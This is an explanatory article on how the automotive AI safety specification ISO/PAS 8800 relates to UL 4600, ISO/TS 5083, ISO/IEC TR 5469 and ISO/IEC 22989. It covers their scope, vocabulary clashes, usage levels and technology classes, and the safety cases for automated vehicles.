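# How ISO/PAS 8800 relates to UL 4600, ISO/TS 5083, ISO/IEC TR 5469 and ISO/IEC 22989

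## What does each document cover, and who wrote it?

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is a specification for the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) built into road vehicles. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, published it. UL 4600, from the standards organisation UL Standards & Engagement, covers the safety of whole products that operate without human supervision. ISO/TS 5083, also from ISO, covers automated driving systems (ADS), meaning hardware and software that together perform the entire driving task. ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a report on AI in safety functions in any industry, and ISO/IEC 22989 defines AI terms. ISO produced these last two with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

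### Why AI in a vehicle falls under several documents

Vehicle safety had two standards of its own before ISO/PAS 8800, because a vehicle can do harm in two different ways.

ISO 26262, a series of standards on vehicle electronics, covers functional safety. ISO (2022) restates the definition of functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. For example, a memory chip in the power steering could fail and make the car swerve. Engineers working to ISO 26262 look for such hazards in advance, set vehicle-level safety goals, and take measures against the random hardware failures and systematic failures that could violate those goals.

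A vehicle can also cause harm when every part is working. For example, a camera for automatic emergency braking may fail to recognise a pedestrian in front of a low sun. This is a functional insufficiency, a shortfall in specification or performance that can cause harm even when nothing has broken. ISO 21448, "Safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers such insufficiencies and breaks the event into steps. The low sun is the triggering condition, which activates a weakness in the camera's software. The missed pedestrian is an "output insufficiency" of the camera, and the failure to brake is the hazardous behaviour of the vehicle.

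ISO calls ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 complementary. Engineers applying ISO 26262 assume that the intended function is safe and look for departures from it, while engineers applying ISO 21448 examine whether the intended function itself is safe.

Both ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 apply to machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from data. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) warns that it is hard to explain why such functions behave as they do, or to guarantee their performance. These problems fall mostly under ISO 21448. But the learned model also runs on a chip that can fail, so ISO 26262 applies too. Neither standard was enough for machine learning. ISO 21448 covers it in one part of an annex, and ISO/PAS 8800 has a whole annex on the gaps that machine learning exposes in ISO 26262.

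A sound AI component is not enough to make a vehicle safe. The other documents exist because somebody also has to argue that the whole vehicle is safe, and because engineers from different fields need to mean the same thing by "model" or "training".

### What the letters in the names mean

The abbreviations indicate how much force a text has. ISO/IEC (2026) set out the differences in their common rules of procedure:

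- An *International Standard* is what ISO treats as its core product. It passes if two-thirds of the votes of the actively participating national bodies are positive and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative.
- A *Technical Specification* (TS) suits a subject still under development. It also needs two-thirds of the participating members that vote.
- A *Publicly Available Specification* (PAS) meets an urgent market need, and a simple majority is enough. It lives for six years at most, after which it becomes another type of document or lapses. For ISO/PAS 8800 that means around the end of 2030.
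- A *Technical Report* (TR) is purely informative. It may contain no requirements, and not even recommendations.

UL 4600 comes from UL Standards & Engagement, which is outside this system and describes itself as a nonprofit that develops standards through consensus (UL Standards & Engagement, 2026). Under its *ULSE ANSI Accredited Procedures* (2025), a Technical Committee develops each standard by rules that the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) has accredited.

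Three of the five documents contain safety requirements that a company can claim to meet. ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause headed "Requirements for conformity". ISO (2025) presents ISO/TS 5083 as "guidance and requirements". The scope statement of UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (UL, 2023), describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient. ISO/IEC TR 5469 has no requirements because it is a Technical Report. ISO/IEC 22989 has the highest formal rank of the four ISO documents, but it covers terms and concepts, so a manufacturer cannot show that a car is safe by conforming to it.

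None of the five documents is law by itself. ISO standards are voluntary, though a government can give one legal effect by referring to it in a regulation. China, by contrast, has issued a mandatory national standard for automated driving, GB 44721—2026, which is due to take effect on 1 July 2027 (唐 and 周, 2026, *自动驾驶系统安全要求国家标准发布*, Xinhua news agency). It sets a common safety baseline for admitting vehicles with level 3 and level 4 systems to the market.

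Those levels come from a scale of driving automation that runs up to 5. At level 2 the driver still has to pay attention. At level 3 the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over when it issues a request. At level 4 the person in the driver's seat is only a passenger while the system is engaged.

| Document | Publisher and committee | Date and current edition | Type | Object covered | Automation levels |
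|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | ISO, TC 22/SC 32 (road vehicles, electronics) | December 2024, first | Publicly Available Specification | AI components and systems inside a vehicle | Any |
| UL 4600 | UL Standards & Engagement, a Technical Committee | March 2023, third | UL consensus standard | Whole autonomous product, with the services and infrastructure it relies on | Operation without human supervision |
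| ISO/TS 5083 | ISO, TC 22/SC 32 | April 2025, first | Technical Specification | Vehicle with an automated driving system | 3 and 4 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | ISO and IEC, JTC 1/SC 42 (artificial intelligence) | January 2024, first | Technical Report | Safety functions in any industry | Not tied to driving |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | ISO and IEC, JTC 1/SC 42 | July 2022, first | International Standard | AI terms and concepts, for any organisation | Not tied to driving |

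Vehicle engineers in subcommittee SC 32 prepared ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/TS 5083, as well as the earlier ISO 21448. Within SC 32, ISO assigned ISO/PAS 8800 to working group 14, "Safety and Artificial Intelligence". AI specialists in SC 42 prepared the two general documents, ISO/IEC TR 5469 and ISO/IEC 22989. The two subcommittees define functional safety in different words.

Most of these editions will soon be out of date. ISO lists both of its vehicle documents as due for revision. Work on a second amendment to ISO/IEC 22989 began in October 2025, according to the project entry for ISO/IEC's *Information technology*. ISO/IEC is also developing a multi-part Technical Specification to succeed TR 5469. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, was still a committee draft in April 2026.

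### What ISO/PAS 8800 covers

According to ISO's catalogue entry, ISO/PAS 8800 applies only to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles. It excludes mopeds and one-off systems in special vehicles, such as controls designed for drivers with disabilities. It addresses the risk of undesired vehicle behaviour caused by output insufficiencies, systematic errors or random hardware errors in an AI element. Two older standards treat these causes separately, with ISO 21448 covering insufficiencies and ISO 26262 covering systematic and random hardware errors.

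The document covers the interaction between a vehicle and AI systems outside it, but not the development of those systems. A roadside unit that detects objects and reports them to passing cars can affect safety directly, and a remote service that monitors vehicles in the field can affect it indirectly. ISO suggests that developers of such systems may still use the document as a reference where their own field has no guidance.

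ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on how far engineers can trust the frameworks and software tools they use to build a model, but it offers no specific guidelines for tools that themselves use AI methods.

ISO states in the introduction that the document is not restricted to particular AI methods or vehicle functions. According to the catalogue entry, it focuses primarily on machine learning but does not detail specific methods such as deep neural networks. A team using another kind of AI will probably get less help from it.

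A piece of AI is in scope if engineers can foreseeably give it safety requirements. It may perform a function itself or serve as a safety mechanism that guards another function. A program that recommends music would presumably be out of scope.

The test also makes ISO/PAS 8800 broader than ISO 21448 in one respect. ISO gives the example of an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance. ISO 21448 applies where safety depends on proper awareness of a situation, and where the vehicle gets that awareness from sensors and complex processing. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the engine control unit, but ISO 21448 does not, because the unit does not monitor the road. ISO/PAS 8800 is therefore not limited to self-driving cars, and much of the AI it covers could be in vehicles driven entirely by humans.

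ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard analysis and risk analysis, which determine what could go wrong at the vehicle level and how bad it would be. ISO assigns that work to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, or to more specific documents such as ISO/TS 5083. For the engine controller, a team would first use ISO 26262 to identify a hazard, such as unintended acceleration, and set a safety goal against it. A company therefore cannot use ISO/PAS 8800 alone, because it refines requirements on the AI that this earlier work must first produce.

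ISO/PAS 8800 sets out principles for building an assurance argument, which is a reasoned case, specific to each project, that the AI system meets its safety requirements. It does not supply a checklist of thresholds because, according to ISO, AI applications vary too much and the state of the art moves too fast to set detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low level of remaining risk. This shifts much of the burden onto the people who write and check the argument.

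### How the project began

The British Standards Institution posted ISO's original proposal for public comment under the title *Road Vehicles -- Safety and Artificial Intelligence*. It was largely a plan to consolidate existing guidance on AI, which appeared in an annex to ISO 21448 and another to ISO/TR 4804, an earlier report on automated driving. The new document would help harmonise the two annexes and extend them with specific guidance on the safety properties of AI and the evidence for them. It would also build on TR 5469, then unfinished, and address gaps in ISO 26262, including the qualification of software tools.

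In September 2021, ISO (2021) presented the ISO/PAS 8800 project to GRVA, the United Nations working party on automated and connected vehicles, which agreed to hear updates. In March 2023, Simkin (2023), in *AI and Functional Safety*, listed the planned specification with ISO/IEC 22989, TR 5469, ISO 21448 and ISO/TS 5083 on a slide about standards for AI in vehicles. The slide did not include UL 4600. Simkin expected TR 5469 within weeks, ISO/TS 5083 by the end of 2023 and ISO/PAS 8800 by March 2024. All three came out later than that: TR 5469 in January 2024, ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 and ISO/TS 5083 in April 2025. National bodies voted on the final draft of ISO/PAS 8800 between 21 August and 16 October 2024, according to the cover of the ISO draft.

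The delays matter for how the documents fit together, because ISO/PAS 8800 was being aligned with texts that were still changing. In the meantime, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025) (ISO/TS 5083) replaced ISO/TR 4804. The published ISO/PAS 8800 therefore cites an annex of ISO/TS 5083 where the proposal had cited one of ISO/TR 4804, and it has to cite that annex from a draft.

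### The relationships that ISO states

The published introduction includes a table, Table 1–1, on how ISO/PAS 8800 relates to five other publications.

The table describes ISO/PAS 8800 as "a tailoring or extension" of both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for the AI elements of a system. Tailoring means adapting the requirements of an existing standard to a particular kind of system. These two standards have the closest ties to ISO/PAS 8800 in the table. Only their entries refer to the clause on conformity, so a company that wants to claim conformity has to deal with both older standards.

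ISO/PAS 8800 is less closely tied to the general AI documents. It uses the AI definitions in ISO/IEC 22989 unless they conflict with safety-specific ones, and it treats the safety-related properties of AI as a subset of the general properties in that standard. It also adapts a framework from TR 5469 to road vehicles. The table lists the adapted parts as safety properties, virtual and physical testing, confidence in AI development frameworks, and architectures that use redundancy. It omits TR 5469's system of classes and usage levels, at least as explicit categories.

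By contrast, ISO/TS 5083 borrows from ISO/PAS 8800, which its Annex B applies to automated driving systems.

UL 4600 is not among the five publications in the table. All five come from ISO, alone or with IEC, and three are road-vehicle publications. ISO/PAS 8800 has a separate bibliography, so the omission from the table does not prove that its authors ignored UL 4600. But a manufacturer using both documents will find no official account in the introduction of how they fit together.

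## How does ISO/PAS 8800 use the general AI documents?

ISO/PAS 8800 takes much of its vocabulary from ISO/IEC 22989 and several of its methods from ISO/IEC TR 5469, but it does not adopt either document in full.

### Words that mean different things

ISO/IEC 22989 defines terms for AI in general, data, machine learning and neural networks. Some common AI terms already had another meaning in safety engineering.

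ISO/IEC TR 5469 gives two definitions of "risk". In functional safety, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. In the organisational sense, taken from the risk management standard ISO 31000, risk is the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and that effect can be positive. Suppose a team keeps one list of "AI risks" and scores each by its effect on the project. Late delivery of training data could then rank above a failure to detect a pedestrian. A safety assessor could do little with that list because the scores do not reflect the probability or severity of harm.

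"Validation" causes a subtler confusion. In machine learning, developers validate a model during training to check whether it has converged and they can stop. In safety engineering, validation means showing that the finished system is safe for its intended use. A supplier who reports that a model "passed validation" may only mean that its errors on held-back images stopped falling, while a vehicle engineer could take the report to mean that the model is safe to use on the road. ISO/IEC points out that convergence is a precondition for testing and does not guarantee the quality of the product. ISO/PAS 8800 has separate subclauses on dataset validation and on safety validation of the AI system, so "validated" needs a qualifier even there.

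"Autonomous" has a narrower meaning in the AI documents than in UL 4600. In a table that ISO/IEC derived from ISO/IEC 22989, an autonomous system can change its own operating domain or goals without outside control or oversight. A system that performs its entire mission without intervention is one level lower, at "full automation". UL 4600 covers "autonomous products", which operate without human supervision. A robotaxi confined to one city would be autonomous in the UL 4600 sense but not in the AI sense, because it cannot decide to operate elsewhere. A company that cited the AI definition in its safety case would be claiming that the car has an unwanted ability to change its own operating domain or goals.

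ISO's rule that safety definitions take precedence settles such conflicts inside ISO/PAS 8800. The rule does not change the documents that AI suppliers send to carmakers, so someone still has to check what their terms mean.

ISO/IEC 22989 includes general AI properties such as explainability, which means that a system can express the important factors behind its results in a way people understand. ISO/PAS 8800 deals only with safety-related properties, so fairness would presumably count only where it affects the chance of injury, for example if a detector misses people in wheelchairs more often than other pedestrians.

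### Which standard applies to which layer

Clause 6.3 of ISO/PAS 8800 maps the layers of abstraction in ISO 26262, ISO/IEC 22989 and ISO/PAS 8800 onto one another. The mapping depends on the term "AI system". *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), a paper on the safety of automated driving, contrasts the broad definition in ISO/IEC 22989, which resembles the one in the EU's AI Act, with the narrower one in ISO/PAS 8800, where an AI system is an item or element that uses one or more AI models. In ISO 26262, an "item" is the complete system that delivers a function at vehicle level, and an "element" is a part of it.

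The restricted definition is only as precise as the term "AI model". TR 5469 takes its definition of a model from ISO/IEC 22989: a physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation of a system, process or data. Read literally, this would include a textbook equation for braking distance, so a team using it to decide what counts as AI would also need its own judgement.

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of AI that estimates a battery's state of charge, divides the layers between the two vehicle documents as follows:

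- The full item falls under ISO 26262, and so do all elements that contain no AI.
- The AI system inside the item falls under ISO/PAS 8800.
- AI models inside the AI system fall under ISO/PAS 8800.
- Other components inside the AI system return to ISO 26262. The paper's example is a conventional pre-processing step.

Engineers derive safety requirements for the item, break them down through these layers, and allocate the AI-related ones to the AI system. One AI system can therefore need two kinds of assessment, and a team has to know its model's boundaries before dividing the work.

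The layers in ISO/IEC 22989 describe what it takes to build and run AI, whereas ISO 26262's layers describe what a vehicle consists of. ISO/IEC TR 5469 reproduces the AI layers, which run from AI services through machine learning, with its models, tools and data, down to cloud computing and the resources for computation and storage. The two sets of layers cannot match one to one. Training data, for example, is a layer of the AI ecosystem but not a part of the car, and ISO/PAS 8800 has a separate clause for it.

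### The levels and classes of ISO/IEC TR 5469

TR 5469 starts from IEC 61508, the general series of standards for industrial functional safety. According to ISO/IEC, mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI, and some explicitly forbid it. The report therefore gives an example scheme for working out how far a team can still rely on those standards. The team classifies its AI by usage level, which is the role the AI plays in relation to a safety function, and by technology class, which is how far the team can apply existing standards to it.

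| Usage level | Role of the AI | Does ISO match ISO/PAS 8800 to this level? |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-relevant system, where automated decisions are possible | Yes |
| A2 | Part of a safety-relevant system, without automated decisions (for example, diagnostics) | Yes |
| B1 | Used only during development, for a function that can make automated decisions | No |
| B2 | Used only during development, for a function that cannot | No |
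| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | Yes |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | No |

ISO/IEC's example for level C is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. Level C also includes AI that provides extra risk reduction and whose failure would not be critical. At level D, a barrier such as a software sandbox prevents the AI from affecting the safety function.

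The technology classes are:

- Class I: engineers can develop and review the technology with existing functional safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- Class III: existing standards are not enough, and no known methods fill the gap.

The class depends on more than the type of algorithm. A simple linear function with parameters set by an engineer can be Class I, and a function learned from data can be too if engineers can analyse and verify its parameters afterwards. Neural networks are usually too complex for this kind of analysis. One component can also contain elements of different classes. For example, the C++ libraries that run a neural network may be Class I while the network itself is Class II or III.

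ISO/IEC gives several reasons why established methods fall short for such models. One is that training data replaces a written specification, so testers have no individual statements to check the behaviour against. Another is that engineers usually design measures against particular risks in conventional software so that they can test each one separately, but they cannot do this in a trained model. For example, images added to the training data to improve detection at night may also change how the model behaves in rain.

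The team then combines the level and the class. The risk reduction concepts of existing standards apply to Class I at every usage level and to every class at level D. At levels A1 to C, an "appropriate set of requirements" applies to Class II. For Class III at those levels, ISO/IEC knew of no appropriate set of properties and methods when it published the report in January 2024.

That phrase is the same for all five levels from A1 to C, so the scheme gives less direction than it first appears to. A team can see from it that a gap exists, but has to work out how to fill it using existing safety concepts and the literature reviewed in the rest of the report. The scheme does set one firm restriction. At levels A1 to C the AI may learn only during development, so a model that keeps learning in use fits only at level D.

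### From properties to acceptance criteria

For AI that existing standards do not fully cover, TR 5469 describes a three-stage realization principle. The stages are acquiring data, inducing knowledge from that data and from human expertise, and processing inputs to generate outputs. ISO/IEC derived them from a figure in ISO/IEC 22989. The stages, which are not a life cycle, are mainly meant to include data in a safety engineer's view of the system.

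For each stage, the team chooses desirable properties, breaks them down into topics, and selects methods to address each topic. It derives acceptance criteria from these methods, such as a limit on estimated uncertainty. It then argues that these criteria are consistent with a risk acceptance criterion that does not depend on the technology, such as keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable". ISO/IEC TR 5469 mentions an assurance case as one way to present this argument, which brings the approach close to the assurance argument in ISO/PAS 8800.

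### What ISO/PAS 8800 adopts and what it leaves out

ISO lists four parts of this framework that it adapted to road vehicles.

The safety properties concern, for example, how well people can understand the model and whether it tolerates small disturbances in its input. ISO/IEC also discusses drift, in which the inputs a system receives in use become less like its training data, perhaps because the season changed or somebody replaced a sensor.

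ISO/IEC treats virtual and physical testing as complementary. Simulation lets engineers inject faults and run scenarios that would be too dangerous or expensive on a road. Physical tests reveal effects that are hard to simulate, such as hardware delays, and show whether the simulator matches reality. Engineers also need to check the simulator, in proportion to its use. If the vehicle will never operate at night, for example, they do not have to validate the sensor models for low light.

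Developers usually train models with off-the-shelf software that has no safety certificate, which makes it hard to have confidence in development frameworks. ISO/IEC distinguishes between training a model and running it, giving the example of TensorFlow, a framework for developing and training models, and TensorRT, which converts models into a certified engine that runs them.

The redundancy patterns assume that the AI will sometimes be wrong:

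- A monitor can detect unsafe behaviour and switch to a conventional backup.
- A supervisor can confine the AI's output to a safe range. If the limits are too simple, the AI ends up imitating the limiter and adds nothing.
- Several models can vote on the output. This helps most when they differ in their training data, development teams or hardware, since identical models may fail together.

ISO/PAS 8800 uses a scope test instead of the levels and classes. A use is in scope if engineers can foreseeably allocate safety requirements to the AI. ISO matches the uses that pass this test to levels A1, A2 and C, and says the levels can still help a team work out its requirements. ISO equates cases where ISO 26262 alone is sufficient for an AI technology with Class I.

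A carmaker loses little by using the allocation test instead of the six levels to decide what is in scope. The test is easier to apply, and it also excludes level D, because isolated AI has no safety requirements to meet. Losing Class III may matter more. With Class III, a team using TR 5469 can conclude early that no known method is good enough for its technology. A team working only from ISO/PAS 8800 would have to reach that conclusion through its own assurance argument, probably after investing heavily in the design.

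### Three cases

A lane-detection network whose output steers the car has usage level A1, because it is part of a safety-relevant system and contributes to automated decisions. It is probably Class II. ISO/IEC classifies a camera network the same way in its own automotive example, reasoning that methods exist for each property the network needs. One such property is "specifiability", which covers how the team specifies its data and labels. In ISO/IEC's illustration, two independent annotators mark the lane boundaries in each image pixel by pixel, and a third re-annotates a random 10%.

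Labels alone would not be enough. ISO/IEC has four criteria for the data, all tied to the hazard analysis:

- Every safety-relevant scenario has corresponding data.
- The test data cover all reasonable variations of the situations that cause each risk.
- For each such situation, the test data are large and diverse enough.
- Results stay stable when the input varies in ways that a person would regard as the same situation.

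For lane detection, the scenarios might include worn markings and temporary yellow lines at roadworks. ISO/PAS 8800 applies to the network because engineers can set safety requirements for it, such as a maximum error in lane position.

A network can also monitor a conventional controller, for instance by looking for abnormal behaviour in the software that manages an electric motor. If it only supplies a diagnosis, its level is A2. If its alarm can shut the motor down with no further check, A1 seems the better fit, because the AI then takes part in an automated decision. If the controller is already safe enough without the network, which only adds protection, the level is C. ISO/IEC acknowledges that the evaluation can change with how critical the diagnosis is. The class is likely to be II for a neural network, but could be I for a simple model whose parameters engineers can verify. ISO/PAS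 8800 covers the monitor at any of these levels as long as it has safety requirements to meet.

An AI coding assistant that helps to write braking software is harder to place. The carmaker uses it only during development, so its level is B1 or B2, depending on whether the software being written makes decisions, not on how independently the assistant works. Automatic emergency braking does make decisions, so an assistant used to write it is at B1. Its class is debatable. If engineers review and test all the code as strictly as they would a colleague's, those checks could count as the additional methods of Class II. If they instead rely on the assistant's code being correct, it is hard to see which known method would justify that, and Class III looks more accurate.

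ISO/PAS 8800 does not appear to cover this assistant. ISO does not match levels B1 and B2 to its guidance, and it limits the scope to systems installed in series-production vehicles. The scope does include interactions with AI outside the vehicle that can affect safety directly or indirectly, which could be read to include a coding assistant because bad code affects safety. But ISO's examples are roadside units and monitoring services, which deal with vehicles already on the road, while a coding assistant finishes its work before the car is sold.

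Clause 15 does not bring the coding assistant back into scope, because that clause covers tools for developing AI models. Training frameworks are an example, and they are usually conventional software. The assistant is AI, but in this case it produces conventional software. If it wrote the training program for the lane-detection network, or if another AI labeled the images, Clause 15 would apply to that AI as a tool for developing AI models. Even then, ISO offers no specific guidelines for tools that are themselves AI.

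The braking code still falls under ISO 26262, which also requires some development tools to be qualified. Of the two AI documents on safety, only TR 5469 has AI-assisted development of safety functions in its scope, but it contains no requirements.

### From description to requirements

ISO/IEC TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, is meant to change that. Its proposal appears in *Artificial intelligence*, an entry on the British Standards Institution's site for comments on drafts. The proposers argued that general functional safety standards do not fully cover AI, which makes it hard for industries to adopt the technology.

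According to BSI, AI specialists from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 and functional safety specialists from IEC subcommittee SC 65A are developing the new document in a joint working group. That should help with the clashes of vocabulary, since both sides have to agree on one text.

The work began as a single document, which ISO/IEC split in May 2024 into three parts covering requirements, guidance and examples of application. National bodies could comment on the committee draft of part 3 until 11 April 2026. The catalogue entries for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* and for part 2 date from 6 May 2024, when the projects were registered, so they don't reliably show how far those parts have progressed.

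Part 1 of TS 22440 matters most to carmakers. Once it is published, a company could claim conformity to it and a customer could write it into a contract. Suppliers that sell the same chip or software to makers of robots and cars would have a reason to prefer one general specification. Carmakers could then receive evidence built around TS 22440 and have to fit it into an argument built around ISO/PAS 8800. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's entry for part 1, describes it as intended for use with the applicable functional safety standards, so it would not replace the vehicle standards.

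The coding assistant would be affected too. The planned scope of part 1 includes AI used to design, develop and verify safety-related functions, so it could contain the requirements for such tools that ISO/PAS 8800 lacks. If the working group keeps the technology classes, Class III, which now describes the state of the art, could become a reason to refuse a design.

Part 1 will also have requirements on terminology, while ISO plans a separate vocabulary for vehicles in *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*. Unless the committees coordinate, carmakers could have to reconcile two sets of definitions.

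## How does ISO/PAS 8800 fit into the safety case for a whole automated vehicle?

The assurance argument that a team builds under ISO/PAS 8800 covers only the AI system. To put a self-driving car on the road, a company also needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the whole product is acceptably safe for a stated use. ISO/TS 5083 sets out the development work that leads to a safety case, and UL 4600 gives criteria for judging the case.

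### The steps in ISO/TS 5083

ISO/TS 5083 contains requirements, unlike ISO/TR 4804, the 2020 report it replaced. ISO also added more on the conditions outside the automated driving system that must hold for the vehicle to be safe.

Ward, in *ISO/TS 5083 Has Landed*, calls ISO/TS 5083 the first international engineering standard dedicated to the safety of automated driving systems. Ward may be inclined to favour it, since his employer, HORIBA MIRA, led the UK delegation to the working group and sells training in the standard. But the gap Ward describes is real, because engineers originally developed ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for cars with human drivers, although ISO 21448 now includes automation levels 3 and 4.

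The main clauses follow the life of a product:

1. The team defines the feature. A feature is a function at one level of automation within an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions it is designed for, such as certain roads or times of day. ISO's examples are a highway pilot and automated valet parking, and one car can have both.
2. It sets risk acceptance criteria, the rules for how much remaining risk is tolerable. In a November 2024 draft, ISO allows numerical criteria, such as a maximum number of incidents per hour, and qualitative ones. A team can also compare a fault with something drivers already cope with. For example, it might compare an unwanted tug from a lane-keeping system with a gust of side wind.
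3. It derives safety requirements from the criteria. One of ISO's example solutions works from "safety capabilities", the properties a system needs for safe operation. These include how the vehicle behaves after an incident.
4. It designs the system, along with the arrangements around it. Here ISO's examples include instructions for first responders and the organisation of a robotaxi service.
5. It verifies the design by checking that each part meets its specified safety requirements.
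6. It validates the result by checking that the vehicle is safe in the environment where it will operate. One example solution computes collision rates.
7. It monitors the vehicle in operation, which includes collecting field data, managing changes and dealing with crashes.

Setting the criteria before the design makes it harder for a team to pick a target afterwards that the finished car happens to meet. The difference between steps 5 and 6 matters a great deal for AI. If the requirement for a pedestrian detector omits a case, such as people lying in the road, the detector can pass verification while the car fails validation.

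ISO exempts systems already in operation or under development when the document came out. Robotaxis carrying passengers before April 2025 are therefore exempt, though their operators can choose to follow it. The document also does not cover safety during development, such as test drives with unfinished software.

ISO defines the safety case for one feature in one environment, so a car with a highway pilot and valet parking needs a safety case for each. Each case is layered, with a broad claim about the vehicle resting on narrower claims, which rest on evidence or on still narrower claims. ISO says the layers help verify safety arguments, presumably because a reviewer can check one layer while taking the one below as given. An assurance argument for an AI system would fit into a lower layer.

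### The two-way link through Annex B

Annex B of ISO/TS 5083 covers AI in automated driving in about 17 pages. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes ISO/TS 5083 as treating AI algorithms like software components that need their own safety documents and validation steps, in line with ISO/PAS 8800.

ISO's account of how Annex B relates to ISO/PAS 8800 looks circular. In the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800, ISO calls Annex B an application of that document, but also says that the document harmonises concepts "already described" in Annex B and in an annex of ISO 21448. The first statement suggests that ISO/PAS 8800 came first, and the second suggests that Annex B did.

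The history probably explains this. ISO/PAS 8800 grew partly out of the AI annex in ISO/TR 4804. Its drafters added guidance on setting requirements for machine learning, analysing its safety and producing evidence. Meanwhile, ISO was revising the same annex for ISO/TS 5083, which lists further material on AI safety among its main changes. The revised annex therefore probably applies a standard that took some of its ideas from the older version.

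The order of publication added to the confusion. In the August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800, ISO changed a reference to "ISO/TS 5083:2024" to leave the year open. ISO/PAS 8800 came out in December 2024, but the annex of ISO/TS 5083 that applies it to automated driving existed only as a draft until April 2025.

Annex B is informative, so it contains no requirements. ISO/TS 5083 also has no normative references, the documents that a user must have to apply a standard. Although it has a clause on applying other standards, a carmaker's claim to conform to ISO/TS 5083 is not enough to show that the AI conforms to ISO/PAS 8800, so a customer who wants conformity to both should ask for each separately.

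The two texts may soon diverge again. ISO registered a revision of ISO/TS 5083 on 1 December 2025 and marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026. If the committee changes ISO/PAS 8800 first, Annex B will again apply an older text.

### How UL 4600 judges a safety case

UL (2020) announced the first edition of UL 4600 on 1 April 2020. The third edition added self-driving trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The ANSI web store lists the third edition as the most recent.

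Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, was the lead technical contributor to UL 4600. He told Mobility Engineering, in *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, that "we're standardizing the safety case" rather than the product. A company can use any sensors and software if it can explain why the result is safe.

That explanation consists of claims, arguments and evidence. Suppose a company claims that its robotaxi stops for people at crossings without traffic lights. The evidence might be results from several thousand staged crossings. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, including why staged crossings are similar enough to real ones. An assessor will often find the weakness in the argument, since test results can be accurate and still be weak evidence of how the robotaxi behaves on a real street.

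UL 4600 prescribes the topics that a safety case must address and supplies long lists of prompts so that teams don't overlook a hazard. Koopman compares this approach to a standard for infusion pumps, which also works from a list of possible hazards. UL describes the prompt lists as non-exhaustive and expects design teams to add to them. The lists protect well against omissions, but a team can respond to every prompt and still give poor answers.

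According to UL, UL 4600 defines no pass/fail criteria for safety and sets no acceptable level of risk. It also sets no benchmarks for road testing prototypes, so neither UL 4600 nor ISO/TS 5083 is much help with the safety of test drives.

UL 4600 requires an independent assessor. Koopman (2021), in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, says the assessor can work for the same company. The assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts within the development team judge its technical substance. The assessor then reports how far the company has met the requirements, but the company does not have to publish the safety case. These answers are unofficial and predate the third edition. If they still hold, an outsider who hears that a robotaxi "conforms to UL 4600" knows that someone checked the safety case but cannot tell from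 this what argument it contains.

Koopman also connects UL 4600 with safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a specific claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim may be false, and the company can find this out before anyone gets hurt.

UL 4600 covers the validation of any function based on machine learning, but it is technology-neutral and does not mandate a design process. A team that uses a neural network therefore has to show that it validated the network properly. It has to find suitable methods for this elsewhere, and ISO/PAS 8800 is an obvious place to look.

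UL 4600 permits companies to use other safety standards, such as ISO 26262, but doesn't require any of them. Koopman, who helped to write UL 4600, describes it as "an umbrella framework" that makes sure the other standards contribute to the safety of the whole system. He expects most teams to use ISO 26262 or MIL-STD-882, the US military's system safety standard. His role may have influenced his decision to place UL 4600 above the others, but his description fits its contents, because UL 4600 is used to assess safety arguments and much of the evidence for those arguments has to come from other sources.

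### Rivals or complements?

Most commentators treat UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 as complementary. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026), a paper from the engineering society SAE, says they jointly fill a gap that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 leave at levels 3 to 5. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), on how to structure safety arguments, quotes UL 4600 as offering "assessment criteria to determine the acceptability of a safety case". By that description, UL 4600 sounds more like an examiner's guide than a development process.

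*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) divides the work more sharply, assigning the overarching safety case to UL 4600 and the verification and validation of automated driving systems to ISO/TR 4804. By then, ISO had replaced ISO/TR 4804 with ISO/TS 5083, which describes its own safety case. A company that adopts both UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 therefore has two descriptions of what belongs at the top of its safety argument.

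The top claims in UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 differ slightly. The UL 4600 claim is that the product is safe for a particular application in a specified environment. The ISO/TS 5083 claim is that the vehicle "has been developed to achieve safety" for a given feature and environment. A well-designed but poorly maintained robotaxi could satisfy the literal wording of the ISO claim but not the UL claim. The gap is smaller in practice because ISO/TS 5083 has a clause on operation that covers inspection, maintenance and repair.

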